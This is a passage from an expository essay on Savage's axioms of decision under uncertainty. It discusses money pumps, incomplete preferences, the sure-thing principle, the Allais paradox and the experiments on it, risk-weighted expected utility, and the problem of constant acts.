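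In a pump of this type, you have an apple pie and the same circular preferences. You can pay 10 cents to end the trading and keep your pie. If you decline, you can swap the apple pie for a blueberry pie, which also ends the trading. If you decline again, you can swap it for a cherry pie or keep it. At the last offer you would take the cherry pie, because you prefer it to the apple pie. At the second you would take the blueberry pie, because you prefer it to the cherry pie you would otherwise end up with. At the first you pay the 10 cents, because you prefer an apple pie to a blueberry pie even at that price. You have paid 10 cents to keep a pie that you could have kept for free by declining every offer.

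The argument works without assuming that you stay rational after a mistake. If declining the first offer were rational, you would reach the second offer without having made a mistake, and by the same reasoning you would take the blueberry pie. That is worse for you than paying 10 cents, so declining the first offer is not rational.

Some philosophers accept that these pumps work but deny that they prove anyone irrational. A resolute person, who makes a plan and sticks to it whatever they later prefer, cannot be exploited. *Money Pump with Foresight* replies that rationality applies to actions one at a time, so it does not require resoluteness. Hedden also thinks rationality applies only to single decisions, but he uses this to reject money-pump arguments altogether. Each trade is sensible given your preferences, and the whole series was never an option, so you have done nothing you ought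 not to have done. He compares your earlier and later selves to two prisoners who each act rationally and together produce a result that both dislike. He claims only that the pump does not show that circular preferences are irrational.

His objection does not affect a simpler argument. If someone offers you all three pies at once, you face a single decision with a finite menu, yet you will prefer another pie to whichever one you choose. Savage's theorem shows that this cannot happen to anyone who satisfies P1.

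P1 also requires indifference to be transitive, which is harder to accept. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and the last with five, each slightly sweeter than the one before. A person may be indifferent between neighbouring cups because they cannot taste the difference, but still prefer the first cup to the last.

If this person is truly indifferent between neighbouring cups, then by Savage's bonus test they will move to the next cup for a hundredth of a cent. After 400 moves they have gained 4 cents and have a cup with five cubes. They may then pay 10 cents to get the first cup back, which leaves them 6 cents poorer. Foresight could prevent this too, but the example shows that under P1, anyone who prefers one cube to five must have a preference between at least two neighbouring cups that taste the same to them.

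### Goods that are hard to compare

Hedden gives an example of a person who cannot rank two holidays, a scuba trip to Australia and a safari in Botswana. Adding $50 to either trip does not make the person prefer it to the other. The person is therefore not indifferent between the trips, because an indifferent person would take whichever one came with the money.

If "*f* ≼ *g*" in Savage's notation means only that the person does not prefer *f* to *g*, this case violates transitivity rather than completeness. Completeness holds because they prefer neither trip to the other. They do not prefer scuba with $50 to the safari, or the safari to scuba alone, so by transitivity they should not prefer scuba with $50 to scuba alone, but they do. To describe the case as incompleteness, we have to read "*f* ≼ *g*" as "*g* is at least as good as *f*" and allow that sometimes neither act is at least as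 good as the other.

Savage considered allowing some pairs of acts to be incomparable, since this would express the feeling of being undecided. He conjectured that it would prove "a blind alley", losing much power and gaining little realism, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question.

Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), thought completeness was hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. He showed that, for lotteries with known probabilities, someone without complete preferences can still have a utility function. Any lottery they prefer to another has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok used a set of utility functions instead, so that a person prefers one lottery to another only when all the functions in the set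 agree.

Truman Bewley did something similar for probabilities in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which he first circulated in 1986. A person has a set of probabilities, and prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Suppose in the omelet example you can say only that the probability of a good egg is between 0.90 and 0.96.

| Probability that the egg is good | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away |
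|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 93 | 78.2 |
| 0.96 | 96 | 94.2 | 78.08 |

Using the bowl or the saucer is better than throwing the egg away throughout the range, but neither is always better than the other. A bonus of one unit of utility for using the bowl would not change this, since the saucer would still be better at 0.90. Bewley added that people stay with what they are already doing unless they prefer something else, so if you usually use the saucer, you will keep using it.

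Savage was right that a theory without completeness loses some power. It does not single out one probability for the egg, and without Bewley's addition it does not settle whether to use the bowl or the saucer. But it still rules out throwing the egg away. Savage's doubt about realism seems weaker, because many people would recognise themselves in the holiday example. And if the main use of the axioms is to detect inconsistency, it is not obvious that someone with no view about two holidays is being inconsistent.

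A money pump may provide a reason. In Hedden's version, one box contains a ticket for the scuba trip and another contains a ticket for the safari. You first put $50 in either box and later take one of the boxes. Your preferences allow you to put the money in the scuba box and then take the safari box, so you get only the safari when you could have had the safari and $50.

But your preferences don't force you to do this, whereas circular preferences do push you into each trade. You could adopt a policy of never taking something worse than what you have already passed up, and take the scuba trip with the money. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that there are compelling money pumps for both completeness and transitivity, and also argues against resolute choice. Such a policy is hard to justify if only the outcomes still available should matter when you choose. If people may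 also consider what they gave up earlier, the argument for completeness is much weaker than the argument against circular preferences.

### The polite guest

Savage's account also assumes that a preference between two acts stays the same when other acts join the menu. The economist Amartya Sen gave a counterexample. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one.

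When the menu is one apple or nothing, the guest takes nothing, and so by Savage's test prefers taking nothing to taking the apple. When a second apple is added, the guest takes the first apple, though taking nothing is still an option. No single ranking of taking the first apple and taking nothing explains both choices, but the guest's behaviour is sensible.

The usual reply is that the table describes the consequences too crudely. The guest cares about not taking the last apple, so there are three consequences, which the guest ranks from best to worst as taking one of two apples, taking nothing, and taking the last apple. This ranking is transitive and explains both choices.

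Sen has another example that needs a different reply. You would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if the acquaintance offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would go home. You learn about your host from the longer menu. In Savage's scheme, the states include what kind of person the host is, and the new offer changes the probabilities you give them. Your ranking of the consequences can stay the same.

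Once the apples are redescribed, however, P1 requires the guest to rank "taking the last apple" against "taking one of two apples". Savage's test depends on which the guest would choose if only these two options were available, but the same basket can't provide both, so it is hard to say which they would choose.

The person with circular preferences about pies could also use redescription to defend their choices, by claiming that an apple pie chosen over a blueberry pie is a different consequence from an apple pie turned down for a cherry pie. With enough distinctions like this, no pattern of choices would violate P1, and the axiom could never be used to detect a mistake. The reply to Sen therefore works only if people are limited to distinctions they care about. The guest plausibly cares about taking the last apple, but someone eating an apple pie is much less likely to care which other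 pie was on offer.

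## The sure-thing principle

P1 doesn't refer to states, so it could describe a ranking of anything. Savage's second axiom, P2, concerns what acts yield in different states. He introduced it with a story about a businessman.

A businessman is thinking of buying some property and considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democratic candidate was going to win. So he decides to buy without knowing who will win. This reasoning assumes that the purchase does not affect the election.

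Savage called the rule behind it the sure-thing principle. Suppose a person would not prefer *f* to *g* if they knew that event B obtained, or if they knew that it did not. Then they do not prefer *f* to *g* now. If they would also definitely prefer *g* on learning that B obtained, and do not think B virtually impossible, they definitely prefer *g* now. Savage knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps P1.

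Savage did not make the sure-thing principle an axiom. It uses the ideas of knowledge and virtual impossibility, which have no meaning yet in a theory that starts from preferences among acts. He would have needed more axioms just to govern them. He therefore treated the principle as a loose guide to an axiom stated only in terms of preference.

### The axiom P2

Savage thought that whether a person would prefer *g* to *f* if they knew that B obtained could not depend on what the acts yield outside B. To define this preference, we can therefore change the acts outside B until they agree there. Any preference that remains must come from what they yield in B, so it should stay the same whatever consequence they share outside B.

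For example, suppose you are making plans for Saturday, and B is the event that the day is sunny.

| Act | Sunny (B) | Not sunny |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | picnic | cinema |
| *g* | boat trip | cinema |
| *f*′ | picnic | evening at home |
| *g*′ | boat trip | evening at home |

The first two acts agree if it is not sunny, and so do the last two. Under P2, if you do not prefer *f* to *g*, you do not prefer *f*′ to *g*′. In symbols, the axiom covers any four acts and any event B such that

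- *f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) and *f*′(*s*) = *g*′(*s*) for every state *s* outside B, and
- *f*(*s*) = *f*′(*s*) and *g*(*s*) = *g*′(*s*) for every state *s* in B.

For such acts, if *f* ≼ *g*, then *f*′ ≼ *g*′. The same holds for strict preference. If you prefer the boat trip for sunny weather when your plan for other weather is the cinema, you must also prefer it when that plan is an evening at home.

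Many writers call P2 the sure-thing principle, but Esponda and Vespa (2023) distinguish the two in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*. The businessman's principle connects what people choose without knowing whether B occurs with what they would choose if they supposed that it does. P2 adds that their choice under that supposition does not depend on what the acts share outside B. A person could follow the businessman's reasoning and still violate P2 if their choice for a sunny day depended on the plan for a wet one.

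### Preference given an event

P2 lets Savage define preference between acts given B. To compare *f* and *g* given B, we change them only outside B, so that they agree outside B. If the person does not prefer the changed *f* to the changed *g*, then *f* ≼ *g* given B. P2 guarantees that every such change gives the same answer. Without P2, you might prefer the boat trip after one change and the picnic after another, so your preference given sunshine would not be well defined.

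Preferences given B also satisfy P1, because we can change all the acts so that they agree outside B and then apply P1 to the modified acts.

The businessman's principle now follows as a theorem. Suppose *f* ≼ *g* both given B and given not-B. Let *h* be the act that yields what *g* yields in B and what *f* yields outside it.

1. *f* and *h* differ only in B, so *f* ≼ *h*.
2. *h* and *g* differ only outside B, so *h* ≼ *g*.
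3. By transitivity, *f* ≼ *g*.

The same argument works for any finite number of events that exclude one another and cover every possibility, such as the victories of five candidates.

Savage can also define virtual impossibility by calling an event B null if *f* ≼ *g* given B for all acts *f* and *g*. The person is then indifferent between any two acts that differ only in B. For example, the event that a tossed coin never comes down may well be null for you if you are indifferent between two bets that differ only in what they pay in that event. Any part of a null event is null, and so is the union of finitely many null events. If the set of all states is null, the person is indifferent among all acts. Savage took this to mean that the person doesn't care what happens to them, and he excluded the case with a later axiom.

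### Choosing after the news

Savage's acts are timeless, but the businessman could wait for the election result and then decide. Savage describes this without mentioning time by constructing four acts from two. Let *f* be buying, *g* not buying, and B a Republican victory.

| Act | Republican wins (B) | Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₀₀ | buy | buy |
| *h*₀₁ | buy | don't buy |
| *h*₁₀ | don't buy | buy |
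| *h*₁₁ | don't buy | don't buy |

Each row is a plan for both possible results. If the businessman hears that the Republican has won, he will do whatever his chosen plan specifies for that case.

Suppose he chooses *h*₀₁, so he does not prefer *h*₁₁ to it. These two plans agree if the Democrat wins, so given a Republican victory, he considers buying at least as good as not buying. Conversely, suppose he considers buying at least as good as not buying, given a Republican victory. Then he considers *h*₀₀ at least as good as *h*₁₀, and *h*₀₁ at least as good as *h*₁₁, so at least one of the two plans to buy if the Republican wins is as good as any of the four. Preference given B is therefore exactly what he needs to decide once he learns that B obtains.

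This treatment assumes that when the news arrives, he will still want to do what he would have planned. That assumption can be false for people who violate P2.

### The Allais problem

In Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais presented Savage with hypothetical choices designed to cast doubt on the principle. In the version in Savage's book, a person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2 and then, in a separate situation, between Gambles 3 and 4.

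| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't think the chance of a very large fortune makes up for even a small risk of missing a large one. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in Gamble 4 is much bigger.

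No utilities fit both preferences. If a person prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

If the person also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives

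0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000).

This is the opposite of the earlier result, so the two preferences cannot both follow expected utility, however the person values money.

To show the connection with P2, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
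| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Let B be the event that the winning number is between 1 and 11. Gambles 1 and 2 both pay $500,000 outside B. If we replace that shared prize with nothing, we get Gambles 3 and 4. By P2, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

The conflict with P2 depends on this arrangement of the tickets. Suppose Gamble 3 paid $500,000 on tickets 12 to 22 instead. Its probabilities would be the same, but P2 alone would no longer rule out the common pair of choices. That would also require transitivity and the reduction principle, under which preferences between acts depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes refocusing the dispute between Allais and Savage on these two principles.

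Savage himself first chose Gambles 1 and 4. He then saw that if the ticket drawn is numbered from 12 to 100, his choice makes no difference in either situation. If it is numbered from 1 to 11, his choice in both situations depends on whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the gift, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

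Savage was still drawn to his first choices, but he believed he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to order a radio with it, because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly more. The man then realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

Savage's table makes it easier to see what the two situations have in common, but it doesn't prove that the difference is irrelevant. In the first situation, tickets 12 to 100 make the person rich whatever they choose, and someone might think this matters to how much risk to take on the other eleven. Savage accepted that a person who keeps both preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle.

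### How common the Allais choices are

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the Allais pattern is fragile. People are more likely to choose like Allais's subjects when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter lists simple probabilities instead of splitting each gamble into stages.

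The way the gambles are presented can greatly change people's choices. In experiments by the economist John Conlisk in 1989, 44 percent of 236 people made the Allais choices and 7 percent made the reverse ones, Gambles 2 and 3. When he presented the gambles in three steps to 212 others, 11 percent made the Allais choices and 17 percent made the reverse ones. Small prizes also reduced violations of expected utility. In laboratory experiments by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, with a top prize of about $28, only 5 percent of students violated it when the money was hypothetical, and 8 percent when it was real.

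Across the whole collection, Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the Allais choices were about three times as common as the reverse choices when the stakes were hypothetical, and slightly less common than the reverse choices when the stakes were real. This comparison is hard to interpret because hypothetical stakes are usually also larger, since nobody can afford to run the experiment with real millions.

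The fragility of the Allais pattern supports P2 less than it may seem to, because the reverse choices violate expected utility just as much. In one experiment with real money, 56 percent of 155 people made the reverse choices, and only 41 percent were consistent with expected utility. Part of the large variation between experiments is in the direction of the violations. Some of the violations are probably just noise, since a person who tossed a coin for each choice would violate the theory half the time.

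Researchers also disagree about why people prefer Gamble 1. The usual explanation is that people like certainty. Experiments by Stecher and co-authors (2020) instead support the explanation that people dislike the chance of receiving nothing, and provide little or no evidence that certainty itself attracts them. Both explanations fit Allais's problem, where Gamble 1 is the only gamble with a certain prize and the only one that cannot leave you with nothing.

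### Whether people correct themselves

Savage wanted to use his axioms to check his own decisions, so people's reactions when they notice they have violated P2 matter more than how often they violate it. Kenneth MacCrimmon, in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968), gave problems of this kind to 38 business executives and then discussed their answers with them. Many had violated the axioms, and most wanted to change their choices after the discussion. But being interviewed by an expert on decision theory may have pushed them towards the axioms.

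Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to remove this pressure in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem with hypothetical prizes. Those who violated P2 then read Savage's argument for it, and those who satisfied it read Allais's argument against it. When they chose again, the number who violated P2 rose from 17 to 19.

The sample was small, but 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück later went through the same procedure for real money, with much the same result. The share who violated P2 was about 41 percent both before and after reading the arguments. Savage's argument persuaded 53 percent of its readers to comply, while Allais's persuaded 36 percent of its readers to adopt his pattern. Violations went about equally in both directions before the arguments, but afterwards 50 people made the Allais choices and only 11 made the reverse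 ones. Savage's argument seems to have worked better on people who had no particular reason for violating the axiom than on those who had Allais's reason.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the axioms before showing them any particular gambles. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw abstract rules illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, they could have a choice made for them according to the rule or make the choice themselves. They then chose among real gambles, and finally saw every case in which their choices had broken a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

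One of the rules, branch independence, is close to P2. If you prefer one gamble to another when they share a component, you must still prefer it when a different component replaces the shared one. 82 percent of subjects selected this rule and 15 percent selected its opposite. People who had selected the rule violated it 22 times. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 12 of these cases, left the conflict alone in 9, and simply dropped the rule in none.

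This result appears to support Savage, though it comes from a single question with few violations. The results are weaker for a related rule, independence, under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions does not change which one you prefer. People violated independence 96 times in the laboratory. They changed their gambles in 34 percent of these cases, dropped the rule in 16 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 47 percent.

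In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that those who had selected independence changed their gambles to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts. The rate was the same for those who had selected the deliberately unappealing opposite of independence. So some of the online revisions may show only that people will follow a rule when told they have broken it.

The results of these two kinds of experiment are compatible, because a person may find an axiom attractive when it is stated in general terms and still reject what it requires in the Allais problem. Savage thought that people had to test a principle against the cases where it seems to give the wrong answer, which is closer to what Slovic and Tversky asked their subjects to do.

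### Reasoning about what has not happened

A person can also break the businessman's principle itself. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and had been offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days.

| What the students knew | Buy | Turn it down | Pay $5 to wait |
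|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| They had failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| They would learn the result in two days | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Waiting makes sense for someone who would buy only after passing, or only after failing. These figures alone don't show how many students this applies to, because each line describes a different group. Tversky and Shafir therefore asked another group about both results, and about two thirds gave the same answer for each. That leaves at most about one third with a reason to pay for the information, far fewer than the 61 percent who chose to wait. Their explanation was that a student who has passed wants to celebrate and one who has failed wants consolation, but a student who doesn't know the result has no clear reason to go.

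In another of their problems, students imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play it again. 69 percent would play again if they had won and 59 percent if they had lost, but only 36 percent would if they did not know the outcome. Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce this pattern in several experiments in 2001, which makes the evidence from gambles less secure.

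Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The Disjunction Effect Does Not Violate the Law of Total Probability*, define the effect as a violation of the sure-thing principle and deny that it contradicts probability theory. No average of 69 and 59 is as low as 36, but students who do not know whether they won are not a mixture of students who know they won and students who know they lost. Only a principle about rational choice links the choices of the first group to those of the other two.

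Esponda and Vespa tested how much of the trouble comes from people's difficulty imagining an event that has not happened. They gave 1,164 people versions of five problems in which the choice matters only if a certain event occurs. These included a version of the Allais problem, an auction, an election, and Daniel Ellsberg's problem about an urn whose contents are partly unknown. Some people saw the problem in its usual form. Others had to choose as if the event had occurred, and were told what they would receive if it had not. The payoffs were the same in both forms, and everyone chose before learning whether the event had occurred.

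Depending on the problem, between 20 and 70 percent of people chose differently under the two presentations, which violates the businessman's principle. Violations of the standard axioms fell by about half in four of the problems. Merely pointing out that the choice mattered only in one event had no clear effect in the two problems where this was tried, so people seem to need to imagine themselves in the event.

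The exception was the version of the Allais problem in Savage's table, which has a shared prize. In that version, about as many people moved away from P2 under the new presentation as moved towards it. So failing to imagine the relevant event may explain many violations of Savage's axioms, but looking at the tickets Savage's way does not, on balance, move people towards P2 in the case he used it for.

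### The spread of outcomes

None of these experiments settles whether rationality requires P2. Allais thought it does not. In his view, a reasonable person looks at a gamble as a whole, including how widely its outcomes are spread. A 1 percent risk of getting nothing matters a great deal when the alternative is a certain fortune, but very little when the person will probably get nothing anyway. He described this as a form of complementarity, in which the value of one outcome depends on the others.

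Defenders of P2 reply that outcomes in different states are never enjoyed together, unlike goods in a basket. Savage discusses a person who would rather live on army rations than on caviar, but would like even better to have a one-in-ten chance of caviar at each meal. He answers that this person will eat both foods during the year. A single lottery over the whole year's diet leads to only one of them, and the person should prefer certain rations to that lottery. This is a good reply to complementarity in the ordinary sense. But someone can care about the worst that might happen to them without imagining that they will enjoy several outcomes at once.

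Lara Buchak develops this idea in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She agrees that people have probabilities and utilities, but thinks that these leave open how they should weigh the chance of doing well against the risk of doing badly. She adds a function *r*, which gives the weight the person attaches to a probability of doing better. If the outcomes of a gamble, from worst to best, have utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

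REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

The formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, it gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements count for less, so the worst outcomes have more influence.

Suppose that getting nothing has utility 0, $500,000 has utility 1, and $2,500,000 has utility 2.

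| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |

Expected utility favours Gambles 2 and 4, while Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility favours Gambles 1 and 4, as Allais's subjects did. Buchak's formula still satisfies P2 when all four acts rank the states in the same order from worst to best. The acts in Savage's table do not, because tickets 12 to 100 pay more than ticket 1 in Gamble 2 but less in Gamble 3.

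In Buchak's theory, two people who have the same beliefs and want the same things to the same degree can choose differently without either being irrational. In Savage's theory, any difference between rational people's choices has to come from their probabilities or their utilities.

### Consistency over time

Another defence of P2 appeals to what happens when people learn things in stages. Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) is a well-known example. The person in the last table shows how the problem arises.

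She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Suppose that before she chooses, she will learn for free whether the number is between 1 and 11. If it is not, she gets $500,000 whichever gamble she chooses. If it is, she has to choose between $500,000 for certain and a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000. She values the certain prize at 1 and the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she takes the gamble. Before she gets the information, this plan is equivalent to Gamble 2, which she values at 0.9901, compared with 1 for Gamble 1. By her own valuation, she would be better off choosing before she gets the information, and she would give up almost 0.01 units of utility to do so.

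This cannot happen to someone who maximises expected utility. As Savage pointed out, such a person can always ignore free information, so it never makes their prospects worse. He allowed that a sick man might reasonably refuse to learn that he was dying, because the knowledge itself would make the rest of his life miserable. But the information about the tickets does harm only because it leads her to abandon the plan she preferred.

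Buchak accepts that it can be rational to refuse free information. A person could also avoid the loss by resolving to take the certain prize whatever they learn. So this argument, like the money pumps in the last section, works only if rational people cannot be resolute.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Mark Machina rejects an assumption behind the argument. He imagines a mother with two children and one indivisible treat. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. This violates P2. Suppose the daughter gets the treat on heads and the son on tails. The mother prefers this toss to giving the treat to her daughter outright. The two acts differ only on tails, so given tails she prefers her son to have it. By P2, she should then prefer giving it to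 her son outright over a toss in which he wins on heads and his sister on tails, but she prefers the toss.

If the coin comes up heads and the son demands another toss, the mother will refuse because she has already given him a fair chance, even though the options are the same as before. Machina concludes that past risks can matter to a present choice, so the person with the tickets could likewise stick with Gamble 1 because of the risks she has already run. This argument is convincing for the mother, but it is less clear why somebody who already knows that the number is between 1 and 11 should still care about the other 89 tickets.

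### Disappointment and fairness

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome defends the axiom by describing the consequences more fully. The mother cares about fairness. A son who loses a fair toss is in a different position from one whose mother chose his sister without a toss, and if the table includes this difference, her preferences no longer violate P2.

The same method applies to Allais's problem. If you choose Gamble 2 and draw ticket 1, you get nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune, and you may be bitterly disappointed. If you choose Gamble 4 and draw ticket 1, you also get nothing, but you expected that.

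| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing, and bitter disappointment | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Gambles 2 and 4 no longer agree on tickets 1 to 11, so P2 does not apply.

Regret over the rejected gamble is a weaker reason to treat the two situations differently if the person sees the winning number. In both situations, drawing ticket 1 means missing out on $500,000, which they would have won with Gamble 1 in the first and Gamble 3 in the second. If they don't see the number, they can tell themselves after losing Gamble 4 that they would probably have lost Gamble 3 too, but after losing Gamble 2 they know they would have won with Gamble 1.

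The disappointment needed to explain these preferences grows with the value the person places on the larger fortune. Let winning nothing have utility 0, $500,000 utility 1 and $2,500,000 utility *k*, and let disappointment at winning nothing in Gamble 2 lower utility by *d*. The person prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 if 0.1*k* > 0.11, or *k* > 1.1. They prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 if 1 > 0.89 + 0.1*k* − 0.01*d*, or *d* > 10*k* − 11. If *k* is 1.15, *d* must be more than 0.5, which makes the disappointment more than half as bad as losing $500,000. If *k* is 2, it must be more than nine times as bad. Disappointment therefore plausibly explains these preferences mainly in people who value the larger fortune only a little more than the smaller one.

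Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This restriction keeps P2 from becoming empty, but we then need a view about which preferences are rational before we can apply the axiom. Buchak objects that some people prefer Gambles 1 and 4 simply because of the overall spread of outcomes, and expect to feel no worse after losing Gamble 2 than after losing Gamble 4. For them there is no disappointment to add to the table, so their preferences do conflict with P2.

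## Consequences valued the same in every state

P2 lets a person's preferences differ from one event to another. In the Saturday example, you might prefer the picnic given sunshine and the cinema given rain. Savage needed preferences between consequences to stay the same in every state before he could say that one consequence is better than another.

### Constant acts and P3

A constant act yields the same consequence in every state. Six of the 36 acts in the omelet problem are constant, one for each consequence, and none is available to you. Savage uses constant acts to turn a ranking of acts into a ranking of consequences. You prefer a six-egg omelet to a five-egg omelet if you prefer the act that yields the six-egg omelet in every state to the act that yields the five-egg omelet in every state. Since P1 requires you to rank all acts, it also requires you to rank all consequences.

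The third axiom, P3, connects this ranking with preference given an event. For any consequences *x* and *y*, and any event B that is not null,

*x* ≼ *y* given B if and only if *x* ≼ *y*.

Learning that B holds therefore cannot reverse a preference between consequences, reduce it to indifference or create a new one. The axiom leaves out null events because the person is indifferent between all acts given a null event.

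Given P1 and P2, P3 is equivalent to a rule that statisticians already used. The rule applies when the states are divided into finitely many events and two acts each yield a single consequence in each event. If the first act's consequence is never worse than the second's, the first act is not worse overall. If its consequence is also better in some event that is not null, the first act is better. For someone who dislikes washing up, the rule excludes breaking the egg into a saucer and always adding it to the omelet. Savage thought the rule mattered to statisticians because it makes people who agree about consequences agree about some acts, even if their probabilities differ.

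### The bathing suit and the tennis racket

Savage tests P3 on a person who is going on a picnic with friends and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Suppose the person counts owning either one as a consequence. Buying either one is then a constant act, because the person will own it wherever the picnic is. The person prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic will not be near water. This reverses a preference between consequences, so it violates P3.

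Savage replies that owning the suit is not a consequence in his sense. What matters to the person is what happens at the picnic.

| Act | Picnic near water | Picnic near a tennis court |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bathing suit | a refreshing swim with friends | watching friends play tennis |
| Buy the racket | sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while friends swim | a game of tennis with friends |

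If the person learns where the picnic will be, that changes which of these they can expect, but it gives them no reason to change their mind about whether a swim is better than sitting on the beach. Savage thought P3 would always hold if people carried this kind of analysis far enough.

P3 is therefore partly a rule about how to describe consequences. If the value of a consequence depends on the state, its description is missing something the person cares about. The descriptions in the Saturday example also need to include the weather, since a picnic in the rain and a picnic in the sun are different consequences.

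### Acts that nobody could perform

The better description solves one problem but creates another, because Savage's ranking of consequences requires a constant act for each one. There must be an act that gives the person a refreshing swim with friends even when the picnic is nowhere near water. The constant act was easy to perform when the consequence was only owning a bathing suit. The more circumstances a consequence includes, the harder it is to make sense of getting it in every state.

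Savage's proof assumes that these acts exist, but he never lists this assumption among his axioms. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a traveller who chooses to fly to a nearby city and finds that the flight has been cancelled. The choice could lead to "arriving by plane at noon", but not in the state where there is no flight.

Broome's defence of P2 relies on describing consequences more fully. He calls the assumption that any consequence can occur in any state the "rectangular field assumption", and it causes trouble for his treatment of Allais's problem. In that treatment, one consequence is winning nothing and being bitterly disappointed at having missed a fortune. A constant act with this consequence would pay nothing on all 100 tickets, yet leave the person disappointed at losing a gamble they could never have won.

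The philosopher James Joyce makes a related objection in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). For Savage's theory to work, a consequence has to include everything the person cares about. But people care about the circumstances in which they get things, so a complete description of a consequence will often be compatible with only some states.

Savage allows every function from states to consequences as an act, so the trouble extends beyond constant acts. The forum essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that he requires people to rank acts they consider impossible, such as making a coin flip determine whether there is a nuclear attack.

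Replacing each consequence with a sum of money that the person finds equally good would at least make the constant acts possible, since money can be paid in any state. But in an earlier paper, *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015), Gaifman and Liu object that it is unclear what it means for a sum to be as good as a six-egg omelet when the person's task is to finish the omelet. They add that the theory would lose its main attraction, which is that it applies to things other than money.

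### Imagining them or doing without them

Savage can answer that the person only imagines these acts for comparison and does not have to be able to perform them. You know how good a six-egg omelet is, so you can rank an act that would somehow produce one from a rotten egg.

Gaifman and Liu accept that people can imagine such a miracle, but doubt that people can take it seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary possibilities. They also accept Savage's idealisation of a person who never makes a mistake in logic. They object to requiring that this person also treat fantasies as if they were real.

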